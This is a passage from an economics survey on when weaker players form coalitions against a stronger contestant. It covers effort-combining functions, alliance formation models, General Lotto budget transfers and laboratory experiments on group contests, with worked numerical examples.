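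When the prize is private, a larger group needs a stronger reward for numbers to have an advantage. If costs are constant and group members split the prize equally, Cheikbossian and Fayat find that the larger of two groups wins more often only if γ is below 0.5. Its members are also better off only if γ is at most 1/3. This is still more favourable to larger groups than Esteban and Ray's result that, when efforts are simply added together, members of the larger group always gain less from a private prize.

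Whether an actual coalition enjoys such a reward depends on its task and cannot be deduced from the theory. The reward may be large for a march or a petition. For a joint research project, there may be a reward only until every speciality is covered, in which case γ would describe a small team well but a large one badly.

Without the reward, more complementarity lowers the chance of winning for a group whose members value winning differently. The coalition with valuations of 100, 60 and 20 wins 50% of the time at γ = 1, 37.5% at γ = 0.5 and about 28% as γ goes to minus infinity. As γ falls, the member who values winning most can do less alone. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel's 2013 article, *Contests with group-specific public goods and complementarities in efforts*, reports the same pattern for groups with mixed members.

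In the example, at γ = 0.5, a newcomer raises the coalition's chance of winning only if they value the prize at more than 60, the members' average. The threshold is 100 at γ = 1 and about 39 near the weakest-link limit. In *Group size and group success in conflicts*, Kolmar and Rommeswinkel extend the analysis to prizes that are partly private. There too, the result depends on returns to scale, what they call social-interactions effects and, when members differ, the mix of valuations.

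### Negative substitutability and the weakest-link limit

When γ is below zero, adding members makes a group weaker. At γ = −1, one person giving one unit has a strength of 1, but ten people giving one unit each have a strength of only 0.1. This can happen when each new member brings a task that no one else can do. In a relay race where every runner who joins adds a lap, a team of ten equally fast runners takes ten times as long as one runner with one lap.

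Cheikbossian and Fayat find this a poor description of most groups in conflict, where recruits usually come to help with an existing task. They say it may fit a company whose managers get in one another's way, but they analyze only positive values of γ.

Group strength changes abruptly at γ = 0. Two people who each give one unit of effort have a combined strength of 1,024 at γ = 0.1 and less than a thousandth at γ = −0.1. A slightly larger group goes from near-certain victory to near-certain defeat as γ crosses zero. Nothing in an actual contest is likely to change so suddenly, and Kolmar and Rommeswinkel advise caution about results around this point.

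They also write in their 2010 paper that group size stops mattering as γ goes to minus infinity, because only the lowest effort counts. Yet in that limit their formula gives a group of n people a 1/(n + 1) chance of beating one equally able opponent, which favours the smaller side. The difference is hard to see in their diagram because it compares groups of 11 and 10, for which the formula gives the larger group a 47.6% chance.

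The two statements are compatible because they describe different equilibria of the weakest-link rule, which has many. Suppose that three members and their opponent all value the prize at 100. Under the exact weakest-link rule, a member who gives one unit less reduces the group's strength by a full unit. This is enough to sustain efforts of 25 each, and the group wins half the time. The same would be true with thirty members. In the CES function, however low γ is, a small cut by one of three equal members reduces the group's strength by only about a third as much. Each member's effort therefore settles at 6.25, and the group wins one time in four. That outcome is also an equilibrium under the exact rule, but a worse one for the group.

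In their published 2013 article, Kolmar and Rommeswinkel report that substitutability has no effect when the members within each group are alike. For groups of different sizes, this is true only if the function does not reward dividing work. The small-group advantage at negative γ is therefore best treated as a feature of the 2010 formula. For real weakest-link tasks, the safer conclusion is that extra members add no strength, even if everyone coordinates well, and increase the number of people whose low effort or low interest can hold the group back.

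### Best-shot with luck

In the best-shot models above, the same effort always produces the same performance, so a second attempt with the same effort adds nothing. But inventors and codebreakers do not know in advance how good an attempt will be. Each new attempt gives them another chance at an unusually good result, so having more members can help even though only the best result counts.

The following figures are an original calculation. Suppose each member makes one attempt and the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The strong contestant always scores a fixed number of standard deviations above the members' average. If a single attempt has probability q of beating that score, at least one of n independent attempts beats it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. The coalition reaches parity when this probability is one half.

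| Strong contestant's lead, in standard deviations | One attempt succeeds | Attempts for parity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 time in 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 time in 44 | 31 |
| 3 | 1 time in 741 | 514 |
| 4 | 1 time in 31,600 | about 21,900 |
| 5 | 1 time in 3.5 million | about 2.4 million |

A coalition can overcome a lead of two or three standard deviations with numbers that real organisations have. Beyond that, each additional standard deviation multiplies the number of members needed by a larger factor than the one before. Numbers make up for weakness much less well here than in Baye and Hoppe's patent race, where ten small laboratories could match a large one because they all drew on the same pool of ideas. Here the strong contestant draws on better ideas, and most of the coalition's attempts fall far short of them.

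The calculation rests on several assumptions that favour the coalition. It assumes that members' scores are independent, but people who have the same training and read the same books tend to fail on the same problems. If half of the variation in members' scores came from something they all share, a lead of three standard deviations would take roughly 50,000 members to overcome instead of 514. The calculation also assumes that the coalition can recognise its best attempt, which is easy for a chess problem with a checkable solution and hard for a military plan. Finally, it allows the strong contestant only one attempt. If the contestant could make several and keep the best, the coalition would need more members.

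Members have an incentive to free-ride here too, because when 513 others are already trying, one more attempt raises the coalition's chance of winning by only about 0.07 percentage points. A member who values the prize at 100 would make the attempt only if it cost less than 0.07.

The figures for large leads depend on the far tail of the normal distribution, where few real measurements exist. The coalition needs fewer members if very good results are more common than that distribution predicts, but no number of members will be enough if some problems are too hard for all of them.

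### One success against holding everywhere

The two sides of a contest may have different conditions for winning. In *Asymmetric Conflict*, Clark and Konrad (2007) analyse a contest between one attacker and one defender in which the attacker needs to win on only one of several fronts, while the defender must win on all of them. With enough fronts, the defender's expected payoff falls to zero even if it has an advantage on each one, and it sometimes gives up without making any effort.

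Much of this follows from multiplying probabilities. A defender who holds each front 95% of the time, independently of the others, will more often than not lose at least one of 14 fronts.

How much extra members help a coalition against a strong opponent then depends on which side must win on every front. Suppose that A = 10 and r = 1, and that each member fights on a separate front with one unit of effort. The strong contestant divides one unit evenly among the fronts, and the outcomes are independent. If the coalition needs only one success, two members achieve it 31% of the time and three achieve it 54% of the time. Three members are therefore enough to give the coalition at least an even chance, compared with ten when efforts add up.

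If the coalition must hold every front, a single member succeeds 9% of the time, three succeed about 1% of the time, and ten succeed about 0.1% of the time. No number of members gives the coalition an even chance, and each recruit who adds a front to defend lowers its chance further. The coalition would do better to put several members on each front or to reduce the number of fronts.

Chowdhury and Topolyan reach a different result for contests between groups. In their model, the outcome depends on the strongest attack (best-shot) and the weakest defence (weakest-link). Only one attacker exerts effort, while every defender exerts the same amount. If everyone values victory at 100, the active attacker exerts 25 units and each defender up to 25, so the defenders have at best an even chance. This is true whether each side has two members or two hundred. But the defenders' total effort grows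 with their number. At 25 units each, two hundred defenders would exert 5,000 units to hold off an attacking group that exerts 25.

The results differ because chance enters the models at different points. In Chowdhury and Topolyan's model, chance operates once, after the rules have picked out the best attacker and the common level of defence. When each front is a separate contest, chance operates on every front, so each additional front gives the attacker another opportunity to win. A coalition of attackers benefits from having more members only to the extent that their attempts can succeed or fail independently. For example, if ten hackers all rely on the same flaw in a program, fixing that flaw stops all of them.

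The same coalition can need only one member to succeed in one task and need every member to succeed in another. Chowdhury and Topolyan note that only one intelligence agency has to succeed for a plot to be uncovered, but when terrorists attack, they win if any one agency fails. Adding agencies may make it easier to uncover plots and, if each agency has its own targets to guard, harder to stop attacks.

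## Theories of when weaker players ally against the strongest

The models discussed so far assume that a coalition already exists. A weak player can usually fight alone or side with the strong contestant instead, and it will join other weak players only if it expects to do better that way. That expectation depends heavily on what happens after a victory, because allies who win a private prize still have to settle which of them gets it.

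### Pooling fixed strengths

In the simplest model, each player's strength is fixed, like an army already raised, so nobody chooses how much effort to make. Skaperdas (1998), in *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, studies three such players. Two of them can fight the third together, and if they win, they fight each other for the prize. He finds that two players will ally only if combining their strength brings increasing returns, meaning that it counts for more in the contest when pooled than when used separately.

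Under the Tullock function, this comes down to decisiveness. If the two potential allies have strengths s and t, an alliance raises both players' chances of getting the prize exactly when

(s + t)^r > s^r + t^r

and this is true only when r is above 1. The outsider's strength does not enter the condition. Suppose that one player has a strength of 4 and the other two have 3 each. A weak player's chance of ending up with the prize is then:

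| Decisiveness (r) | No alliance | Allied with the other weak player | Allied with the strong player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 28% | 28% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 26% | 35% | 30% |

When r is 2, the two weak players should ally with each other. A weak player allied with the strong one would win the first fight 84% of the time but would then beat its partner only 36% of the time. The strong player would also like an ally, which would raise its overall chance of winning from 47% to 54%, but neither weak player has a reason to accept. If they ally with each other, the strong player's chance falls to 31%. Skaperdas describes this pairing as a tendency rather than a rule.

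*Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts* (Bloch 2010) surveys this literature and includes an extreme case by the political scientists Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook. In their model, countries that together hold more than half of all resources can take the rest. A country survives, however weak it is, if it is essential, which means that it belongs to some majority that would stop being one without it. With strengths of 4, 3, 3 and 1, any two of the first three countries form a majority, so each of those three is essential. No majority depends on the fourth, so the others can eliminate it.

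### The alliance puzzle

Models with fixed strengths leave out the free-riding described in earlier sections. Esteban and Sákovics (2002), in *Olson vs. Coase*, include it. Their three players choose their own effort at quadratic cost, in a contest with r = 1. Allies' efforts add up, but each ally decides separately how much effort to make, and if the allies win, they fight each other for the prize.

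In calculations covering every possible division of strength among three players, no two players ever both want an alliance. The third player always gains when the other two form one. This illustrates the alliance puzzle, which is that alliances are common even though, in theory, joining one often leaves members worse off.

This has two causes, which we can separate by applying Esteban and Sákovics's equations to the earlier example. Suppose a unit of effort now gives the strong player 4 units of strength and each weak player 3, and the prize is worth 100. The figures are an original calculation.

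| Arrangement between the weak players | Chance that one of them wins | Each weak player's expected payoff | Strong player's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 58% | 18.7 | 29.9 |
| Alliance with free-riding and a later fight | 39% | 12.5 | 48.7 |
| Alliance with free-riding, but a peaceful equal split | 43% | 18.4 | 44.9 |
| Alliance with coordinated effort, but a later fight | 48% | 13.3 | 39.6 |
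| Alliance with coordinated effort and a peaceful equal split | 51% | 19.5 | 36.0 |

The later fight between the allies over the prize weakens the alliance most. Two equal players competing for 100 each have an even chance of winning and spend 12.5, so reaching that stage is worth only 37.5 to each of them. They therefore try much less hard against the strong player than they did before the alliance, when they were competing for the full 100. Free-riding reduces their effort further.

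Even with both problems solved, the weak players win less often than when they competed separately, and they are better off only because they spend less. The strong player gains in every version because neither opponent still wants the whole prize for itself.

Free-riding alone can cause the puzzle, even if the allies don't later fight over the prize. In *Tullock contest alliances with proportional prize-sharing agreements*, Boudreau and Sanders consider three equal players with constant costs, two of whom agree to split the prize equally. The alliance lowers the chance that one of the two wins from two in three to one in three. Their combined expected payoff stays the same, while the outsider's quadruples.

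An alliance can benefit one member at the other's expense. If the players' abilities are 8, 1 and 1, a weak player that allies with the strong one can leave nearly all the work to it. The weak player's expected payoff rises from 4.2 to 5.4, while the strong player's falls from 77.8 to 69.5, so the strong player would refuse the alliance.

### Agreeing on the split

Esteban and Sákovics assume that allies cannot sign binding contracts. If allies can sign a contract on how to divide the prize, they don't fight each other over it later, and alliances do form in many of the models that Bloch surveys. These models often end in universal peace, because when everyone joins a single alliance, nobody is left to fight and no effort is wasted. That result leaves the existence of rival alliances unexplained.

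A promise to split the prize equally may help little against a strong opponent. In the table above, it gives each weak player 18.4, slightly less than fighting alone. Esteban and Sákovics, citing an earlier paper, report that peaceful sharing can make an alliance worthwhile when the outsider is much weaker than the two allies together. With two equal allies, r = 1 and quadratic costs, an equal split makes both allies better off if the outsider is 60% as able as each of them, but not if it is 70% as able. Such a promise therefore makes it easier to ally against a weak player than against a strong one.

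Boudreau and Sanders propose dividing the prize in proportion to effort instead. This fully restores each ally's incentive, because the alliance's chance of winning multiplied by the ally's share of the prize equals the ally's chance of winning alone. But it also restores the original outcome, returning the weak players in the example to 18.7. The alliance therefore needs some further advantage to be worthwhile. In Boudreau and Sanders's model, that advantage is lower costs, as when air support lowers the cost of a ground attack and soldiers on the ground find targets for the aircraft. Any such saving lets two equal allies win more than two-thirds of the time.

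As in larger groups, a mixture of the two rules works better than either one alone. The best mixture gives the weak players 19.5 (last row of the table), only 4% more than they get by fighting alone, so modest negotiating costs would cancel the gain.

Allies also need a reason to keep their agreement. Boudreau and Sanders suggest that they may keep it to preserve an alliance they will need again, or because a friendly superpower insists. *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests* (Konishi and Pan, 2021) describes another possibility, from work by Kai Konrad and Wolfgang Leininger, in which the threat of a wasteful fight inside the alliance keeps order. Members put an efficient amount of effort into fighting the enemy, and their leader then pays them peacefully.

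### Limits on spending

Other explanations of the puzzle keep the later fight but change a different assumption. Konrad and Kovenock (2009), in *The alliance formation puzzle and capacity constraints*, argue that alliances can form when players have budget limits "of an intermediate size". Their contest is an all-pay auction, in which the highest spender always wins.

A simple example shows why spending limits could help an alliance. Two equal players who compete for a prize of 100 in an all-pay auction without limits each expect a payoff of zero, because their expected spending adds up to the whole prize. They would therefore gain nothing by first defeating a common enemy. If neither can spend more than 20, both spend 20 and each expects a payoff of 30, so the allies have a reason to win the first round. Pooling also lets them outspend an opponent that neither could outspend alone, provided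 that their limits are not too tight. Very high limits have no effect, so the limits must be intermediate.

Ehrlich, Harmon and Sanders (2020), in *The alliance formation puzzle in contests with capacity-constraints*, looked for the puzzle in American football, where a defence can assign one or two players to cover a receiver. Without capacity limits, their model predicts that two defenders succeed less often than one. But in 8,508 college and professional plays, defensive success rose substantially with double coverage. This is consistent with the idea that capacity limits matter, since a defender can only run so fast. It is weaker evidence about rivals who join forces temporarily, because two defenders on the same team share the victory and have a coach who can see whether they are trying.

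### Efforts that need each other

Konishi and Pan change how the allies' efforts combine, using the CES function from the previous section with constant costs. They keep both the free-riding and the later fight, and players choose freely which alliance to join. Their example is car dealers on the same street, who together attract more customers than a lone dealer and then compete for every sale.

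In one model, rival alliances are stable only when members' efforts are moderately complementary. If one member's effort can too easily replace another's, members leave to fight alone. If members need one another too much, everyone wants to join the larger alliance until it includes all the players. This is equivalent to having no alliance, since the players then fight only among themselves. Between these extremes, two alliances of similar size can be stable, and everyone is better off than in a contest without alliances.

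The middle range can be narrow. For three equal players, their model implies that an alliance of two against one is stable when substitutability γ is between 0.25 and about 0.295. At those values, two people who each give one unit of effort are together 10 to 16 times as strong as one person who does the same. Few tasks reward cooperation that much. The pair needs such a large advantage because, if they win, they use up half of the prize fighting each other over it.

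*Stag hunt contests and alliance formation* (2018) takes a related approach, in which allies' efforts multiply each other. It finds conditions for stable alliances, including some that leave the outsider better off as well. It also finds that the chance to form an alliance can cause a conflict that the players would otherwise have settled, because allies may expect more from fighting together than from a peaceful three-way division of the prize.

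### Less fighting for everyone

Garfinkel (2004), in *Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict*, argues that free-riding can be a reason to form alliances. When everyone belongs to a group and holds back a little, the groups waste less in fighting each other. Members of the winning group still fight among themselves, but the total resources used in conflict can fall.

Suppose that ten equal people compete for a prize worth 100, with r = 1 and constant costs. If they all fight alone, they spend 90 in total and each expects a payoff of 1. If they form five pairs, they spend 20 on the main contest. The winning pair then spends another 50 fighting over the prize, which leaves 25 for each member. Before the contest, each person expects a payoff of 3.

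It is less clear why anyone would stay in a pair. If one person left and the other four pairs stayed together, the leaver and the abandoned partner would each be fighting for the full 100. The remaining pairs would give up because their members are fighting for only 25 each, and the leaver would expect a payoff of 25 instead of 3. Garfinkel's alliances are stable because people look further ahead than this. As Konishi and Pan explain, a member leaves only if the eventual outcome is better once others have responded by leaving too. If all the pairs broke up, everyone's payoff would fall back to 1.

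Garfinkel finds that this works unless there are very few people. The model does not explain coalitions against a dominant player, because everyone in it is equally strong and the gain comes from all sides fighting less.

### Separate fronts against a common adversary

*Coalitional Colonel Blotto Games with Application to the Economics of Alliances* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2008) studies two players who face the same adversary in different places and do not share a prize. Before the fighting starts, one player may give some of its resources to the other. Both can gain from this transfer, even if the recipient gives nothing back, because the adversary moves its forces in response.

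Later work mostly uses a version called the General Lotto game. Each side divides a budget among several contests, and whoever commits more to a contest wins it. The budget only has to hold on average, so players can randomise how much they commit. Unlike effort in the earlier models, unspent budget has no other use, so nobody gains by holding back. If a player with budget X defends contests worth φ in total, and the adversary sends Z against it, the player wins on average

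φ × X / (2Z) when X is at most Z, and φ × (1 − Z / (2X)) when X is larger.

Hakobyan, Shah and Marden (2026), in *Forming Alliances in the Fog of War*, use an example that we can scale up to round numbers. The adversary has a budget of 10. The first player has 4 and defends contests worth 12, while the second has 12 and defends contests worth 10. Their formulas give the following results:

| Transfer | Adversary's budget sent against the first player | First player's average winnings | Second player's average winnings |
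|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 3.16 | 9.00 |
| Second player gives 2 units of budget | 8.5 | 4.24 | 9.24 |
| First player gives up contests worth 1 | 6.9 | 3.18 | 9.59 |

When the second player gives a sixth of its budget to its ally, the ally becomes harder to beat. The adversary then has to spend more against the ally, which leaves it less to spend against the donor. Gifts that benefit both allies always go from the player with more budget per unit of value at stake to the player with less. The donor gains only because the adversary reacts, so the gifts work only if the adversary knows about them.

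The last row is an example of what Shah and Marden (2026) call a contest transfer in *Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games*. One ally stops competing for a prize and leaves it to the other, as when a political party withdraws a candidate and endorses another party's. The first player gives up a twelfth of what it was defending but still wins slightly more on average, because the adversary now commits less of its budget against it.

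Shah and Marden show that transferring only budget, or only contests, benefits both allies in a limited set of games. Transferring budget and contests together can benefit both allies in almost every game. If the allies care only about their combined winnings, all three methods achieve the same maximum.

These results are less encouraging for two players who are weak even in combination. If their fronts are equally valuable and the adversary's budget is far larger than their combined budget, a transfer between them benefits both only when one ally has more than 5.8 times as much as the other. For example, suppose allies with budgets of 0.5 and 6, each defending contests worth 10, face an adversary with a budget of 10. If the larger ally gives the smaller one 0.2, the smaller ally's winnings rise from 1.12 to 1.36 and the donor's rise from 3.87 to 3.91. Two identical allies cannot gain from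 any transfer.

The allies' combined winnings are highest when each has a budget in proportion to the value it defends. They then do as well as one player with both budgets, and win half of the total value when their combined budget equals the adversary's, as in the fixed-effort benchmark. But in the last example, the larger ally would have to give away almost half its budget to reach that maximum, and its own winnings would fall from 3.87 to 3.25. It would need some payment in return.

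When part of a gift is lost on the way, both players can still gain, but in fewer cases. *Inefficient Alliance Formation in Coalitional Blotto Games* (2024) gives the exact conditions. In the table's example, both gain from a gift of 2 even if a fifth of it is lost. If half of every gift is lost, the donor is better off giving nothing.

Hakobyan and colleagues study what happens when the adversary knows all the budgets but the allies do not. They look for gifts that are certain to benefit both allies as long as the true budget is within a given percentage of the estimate. For any percentage below 100%, such gifts exist in some games. In the example in the table, the allies can tolerate an error of up to 24% about the adversary's budget and up to 74% about each other's. The limit for the adversary's budget is lower because the adversary may be weaker than they think. An adversary with a budget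 below 7.6 would already spend its whole budget against the first player, so the second player would have no attack to divert and would gain nothing from its gift.

This risk is smaller against a much stronger adversary. The allies with budgets of 0.5 and 6 can tolerate an error of up to 83% in their estimate of the adversary's budget of 10. Weak allies therefore don't need to know exactly how strong their opponent is, but they must be sure that it will notice the gift and respond as the model predicts.

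### When the allies want the same outcome

Allies that fight on separate fronts do not quarrel over the spoils, because each has its own prize. Allies also have no reason to quarrel if the prize is public among them, meaning that each gains as much from the other's victory as from its own.

Esteban and Sákovics examine the steps between these extremes for three equally able players. If each potential ally gets nothing when the other wins, it expects a payoff of 22.2 without an alliance and 15.1 with one. If it values the other's victory half as much as its own, it expects 38.8 without an alliance and 32.8 with one. If the two agree completely, it expects 52.5 either way, since they have no later fight and each would already work for the other's benefit without an alliance.

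A public prize therefore removes the reason to avoid an alliance, but weak players gain from forming one only if it lets them do something they could not do separately, such as coordinate their efforts. In the example with abilities of 4, 3 and 3, suppose the weak players both value the strong player's defeat at 100, whichever of them takes the credit. If they choose their efforts separately, they win 51% of the time and each expects a payoff of 45.2. If they agree on the efforts that are best for both, they win 60% of the time and each expects 48.0. The strong player's expected payoff falls from 36.0 to 28.0, whereas every alliance over a private prize in the earlier table made the strong player better off.

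With fixed strengths, even players who agree completely may do better by staying apart. If the strengths are 4, 3 and 3 and r is 2, pooling raises the chance that a weak player wins from 53% to 69%. If r is 0.5, pooling lowers it from 63% to 55%, because the contest then depends so much on luck that two separate attempts are more likely to succeed than one attempt of twice the strength.

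## Laboratory experiments on groups and alliances

In theory, coalition members rely on one another to do the work, and two weak players who will later fight over the prize often do better competing separately. Both results assume that people want only to maximise their own payoff and know how to do it. Economists and psychologists have tested these results by paying volunteers, mostly students, to play contests against one another.

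Researchers study group contests in laboratories because effort is hard to observe elsewhere. A spectator can see how well a team performed, but performance also depends on ability and luck. In a typical experiment, participants receive points worth real money and decide how many to spend on winning. A computer then spins a wheel on which each side's segment matches its share of the points spent. This is the Tullock function with r = 1 and constant costs, the case in which theory predicts that free-riding does the most damage.

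### Groups of unequal size

Rapoport and Bornstein (1989) ran the first experiment on group size in contests, with three people against five. Each person contributed either everything or nothing, and the side that contributed more won. According to Sheremeta's review, members of the larger group put in less effort, but their side still won more often. Levine and Palfrey (2007) found the same pattern in laboratory elections, where people in larger groups were less likely to vote but the larger group still tended to win.

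Kugler and colleagues (2010) repeated the contest of three against five but let people choose any level of effort. When the winners split the prize equally, theory predicted that each member of the small group would give 7.8 units and each member of the large group 2.8, so the small group would win five times in eight. But the larger group won more often. It also won more often when the winners divided the prize in proportion to effort, as theory predicted.

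*Inter-Group Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (Abbink, Brandts and colleagues, 2007 working paper, final version 2010) reports an experiment that set one person against a team of four. The same five people played 20 rounds. In each round, everyone received 1,000 points and chose how many to spend on the contest. Every member of the winning side received another 1,000 points. In equilibrium, each side spends 250 points, whatever its size. On average, teams spent more than four times that, and about twice as much as lone players did. At those spending levels, the team has about a two-in-three chance of winning.

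The teams came close to eliminating free-riding. A team that acted as one person would value the prize at 4,000 points and would do best to spend about 910 against an opponent who spends 500. The teams spent slightly more than that. The lone players also overspent. Against a team that spends 1,000 points, a player who cares only about money should spend nothing, because even the first point spent adds no more than one point to the expected prize. At the average levels of spending, the lone player lost about 170 points a round.

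Ahn, Isaac and Salmon (2011), in *Rent seeking in groups*, also studied contests of one individual against a group of four. Effort was well above the predicted level in these contests, as it was in contests between individuals and between groups.

In all the experiments on group size covered by Sheremeta's review, completed in October 2015, the larger group won more often, even where theory favoured the smaller one. These results contradicted the group-size paradox, but most other predictions about what raises or lowers effort held up. For example, people put in more effort when their share of the prize depended on it. However, in the contests described above that let people choose any level of effort, no group had more than five members.

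### Two allies against one player

In *Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013), two allies faced a lone player for a prize of 450 points. In one version, winning allies split the prize equally. In another, they fought each other for all of it in a second contest with the same rules. All players were equally able, and each could spend up to 250 points on a contest. Players kept their roles for 12 rounds, but the computer regularly reshuffled partners and opponents to prevent lasting relationships.

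The table compares the predictions with the results for the last six rounds, when players had some experience. The actual figures are derived from the study's statistical estimates.

| What allies do after winning | Predicted spending, both allies against lone player | Actual spending | Allies' predicted chance | Allies' chance at actual spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the prize equally | 50 against 100 | 148 against 137 | 33% | 52% |
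| Fight each other for it | 18 against 72 | 134 against 165 | 20% | 45% |

When allies split the prize, each spent about 16% of its value. Together they roughly matched the lone player, who spent about 31%, so the contest was nearly even.

The prospect of a later fight should have cut the allies' spending by almost two-thirds, but the actual fall was small enough to be due to chance. In a questionnaire afterwards, 48% of allies who faced a later fight said they had tried to free-ride by spending less than their partner, compared with 31% of those who split the prize.

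After winning together, allies fought each other about as hard as strangers did. Each ally spent about 172 points in the second contest, far more than the predicted 112.5. Strangers who played a two-person contest for the same prize spent about 180, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Allies who reach a second contest tend to be keen competitors, which could hide some goodwill between them, but Ke and colleagues still found no significant difference after allowing for this. The comparison included only 24 strangers, so the study could have missed a modest effect. In the early rounds, players fought harder against a partner who had spent heavily on the alliance. Of the former allies, 38% said they had tried to keep spending low for the benefit of both players, compared with 17% of strangers.

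These results explain how an alliance can win more often than theory predicts, but the alliance puzzle also concerns payoffs. By this report's own calculation from the averages above, allies who split the prize gained about 43 points each per round, while their opponent gained about 80. Allies who had to fight each other did worse than if they had spent nothing, losing about 43 points each per round, because their second contest used up three-quarters of the prize.

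To test whether simply being in an alliance affects behaviour, Ke (2013), in *Fight Alone or Together?*, removed both the incentive to free-ride and the later fight. The prize was again 450 points. In one version, three players fought separately. In the others, two of the three formed an alliance. If they won, they either divided the prize in proportion to what each had spent, or a second draw gave one of them everything, with chances in the same proportion. In theory, everyone should spend 100 points in all three versions.

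Players who fought separately spent about 150 points each. When a draw decided which ally got the prize, each ally spent 148 but the lone player spent only 116, so the pair's chance of winning rose from 67% to 72%. Women who played alone spent little from the start, while men spent heavily at first and cut back sharply in the second half. Ke suggests that people find it discouraging to compete alone when others belong to a group. The effect was not robust, though. When the allies divided the cash, they spent only 127 each and the lone player spent 145, so the pair's chance fell to 64%.

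### Who allies with whom

The experimenters assigned all of these alliances, but in *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests*, Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2013) let two of the three players vote on whether to form one. The prize was 450 points, and if the two players disagreed, the computer chose at random. Forming an alliance and fighting separately should have been equally profitable, so the experimenters charged a 5-point fee for one of them. After the first few rounds, 63% of votes were for an alliance when the fee was for fighting separately, and 49% when it was for the alliance.

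Participants also played rounds in which they could not choose whether to form an alliance, and these rounds showed how much each tended to spend. Those who spent heavily when everyone fought separately were less likely to vote for an alliance. The published version, Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), concludes that weakly motivated players have an incentive to join an alliance and free-ride on strongly motivated ones, who therefore prefer to stand alone.

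Voluntary alliances spent more than those the computer imposed, even though they should be weak if the keenest players stay out. Perhaps people feel more loyal to a group they have chosen. The extra spending helped them little, because the lone player also spent more against them. Voluntary alliances won 48.2% of the time, compared with 47.3% for imposed ones, and their average payoff was lower, at 40.4 points instead of 46.8.

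The strong players in that experiment were more eager to win but no more able than the others. In *Too Big to Prevail*, a 2021 working paper published in a journal in 2022, Ke, Morath and colleagues gave one player more power. Participants had votes instead of choosing effort. Three weak players had four votes each, and the strong player had either seven or nine. Any coalition with a majority won 48 points. The strong player could win with one weak partner, or the three weak players could win together.

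When players agreed on the split while forming the coalition, strength was an advantage. A strong player with seven votes belonged to 86% of winning coalitions, and one with nine votes belonged to 95%. In other sessions, players formed the coalition first and settled the split afterwards, and a split needed more than two-thirds of the coalition's votes to pass. In a coalition with one weak partner, a strong player with seven of the eleven votes needed the partner's consent, because seven is less than two-thirds of eleven, but one with nine of the thirteen votes could keep everything.

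The extra power now hurt the strong player, whose share of the prize fell from an average of 47% with seven votes to 32% with nine, and who belonged to only 49% of winning coalitions, down from 93%. Some weak players still risked allying with the strong player. In 37% of the winning coalitions, the player with nine votes had one weak partner, who received 26% of the prize on average. Three weak players who allied with one another typically got a third each.

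Players with nine votes did no better when they could send messages before the coalition formed. In those sessions, 56% of their promises about the split were false, so weak players were right to be wary of them.

Ke and colleagues provide good evidence that weak players will combine against someone they cannot trust to share. But the rules guaranteed that three weak players would win if they allied, so the experiment does not show whether a coalition formed for this reason would put in enough effort to win a real contest.

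### Groups with unequal members

Sheremeta (2011), in *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups*, compared the three impact functions in contests between groups of three. In some of these contests, the members of one group valued the prize at 90, 15 and 15, and those of the other at 60, 30 and 30. Both groups' valuations summed to 120, but the first group's were more concentrated in one member.

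Under summation, the group with the member who most wanted the prize was predicted to win 60% of the time. It won 41%, because the other group's less interested members gave more support. As predicted, the group with the keenest member won more often under the best-shot rule, where such support adds nothing, and less often under the weakest-link rule, because its least interested members cared so little about the prize.

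When the three members of each group valued the prize at 60, 30 and 30, the members who valued it at 30 sensibly contributed more often under summation (about 70% of the time) than under best-shot (28%). Under the weakest-link rule, members spent between 7 and 7.7 points on average, close to the 7.5 that would have been best for the group. But they often failed to match one another's spending. The lowest effort in a group averaged only 4.8, so about a third of what members spent had no effect on their chance of winning.

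*Not all Group Members are created Equal* (Fallucchi, Fatas and colleagues, 2018) examines contests between groups whose members can differ in ability. Each point a member spent produced one, two or three units of strength, depending on that member's ability, and a group's strength was the sum of what its members produced. Each member of the winning group received 100 points. In one set of contests, a group with abilities of 1, 2 and 3 met a group whose members all had an ability of 2. In theory, only the ablest member of the mixed group should spend points, and the mixed group should win 60% of the time.

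The three members of the mixed group spent almost equal amounts, with the ablest contributing 37% of the total and the least able 30%. The group with equal abilities won 49.8% of contests instead of the predicted 40%. If the ablest member of the mixed group had spent all 89 points that the group spent on average, the group's strength would have been about 266 instead of 183, and its chance of winning would have risen to about 58%. The members may have preferred a fair division of spending to an efficient one. A coalition that divides spending this way gives up much of the advantage of having a very able member.

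### Why groups spend so much

Spending more than predicted improves a coalition's odds only if its members exceed the prediction by a larger proportion than the lone player does. If both sides spend three times the predicted amount, the odds stay the same.

Individuals also overspend in one-on-one contests. According to Sheremeta's review, the median excess across 30 such experiments was 72%, while groups in some experiments have spent five times the predicted amount. Individuals may overspend because they enjoy winning, make mistakes or want to do better than others. The amount also depends on the experiment's design. Sefton and co-authors (2013) found that individuals who saw only their own earnings usually spent more in total than the prize was worth, and that more information about rivals reduced this overspending.

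Enjoyment of winning could favour groups. Two allies must divide the cash, but each can enjoy the whole victory, which makes the prize partly public. A calculation made for this report suggests that this enjoyment does not fully explain the two-against-one results of Ke and colleagues. With an equal split, victory was worth 225 points in cash to each ally and 450 to the lone player. To explain the two sides' combined spending of about 285 points, the pleasure of winning would have to be worth about 254 points to each player. But the allies would then win only about 40% of the time, well below the 52% implied by actual spending.

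If the allies instead acted as one, each side would value victory at 450 points and spend 112.5, and their chances of winning would be equal. This assumption comes closer to the actual odds but predicts too little spending. Both the odds and the spending would fit if the allies cooperated and players also enjoyed winning.

Fallucchi and colleagues also found signs that members care about their group's total payoff. When all members of both groups were equally able, each group should have spent 25 points if its members cared only about themselves, 75 if they cared about their group's total, and 150 if they wanted to beat the other group by as much as possible. Groups actually spent 67. But concern for the group does not fully explain the results, because it should have led groups to spend slightly less when a mixed group faced an equal one, and average spending instead rose to 93.

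Another explanation, which biologists call parochial altruism, combines kindness towards one's own group with hostility towards outsiders. Sheremeta's review finds that experiments often show the kindness but less often the hostility. Coalition members who want to help one another may therefore work hard even if they do not particularly dislike their opponent.

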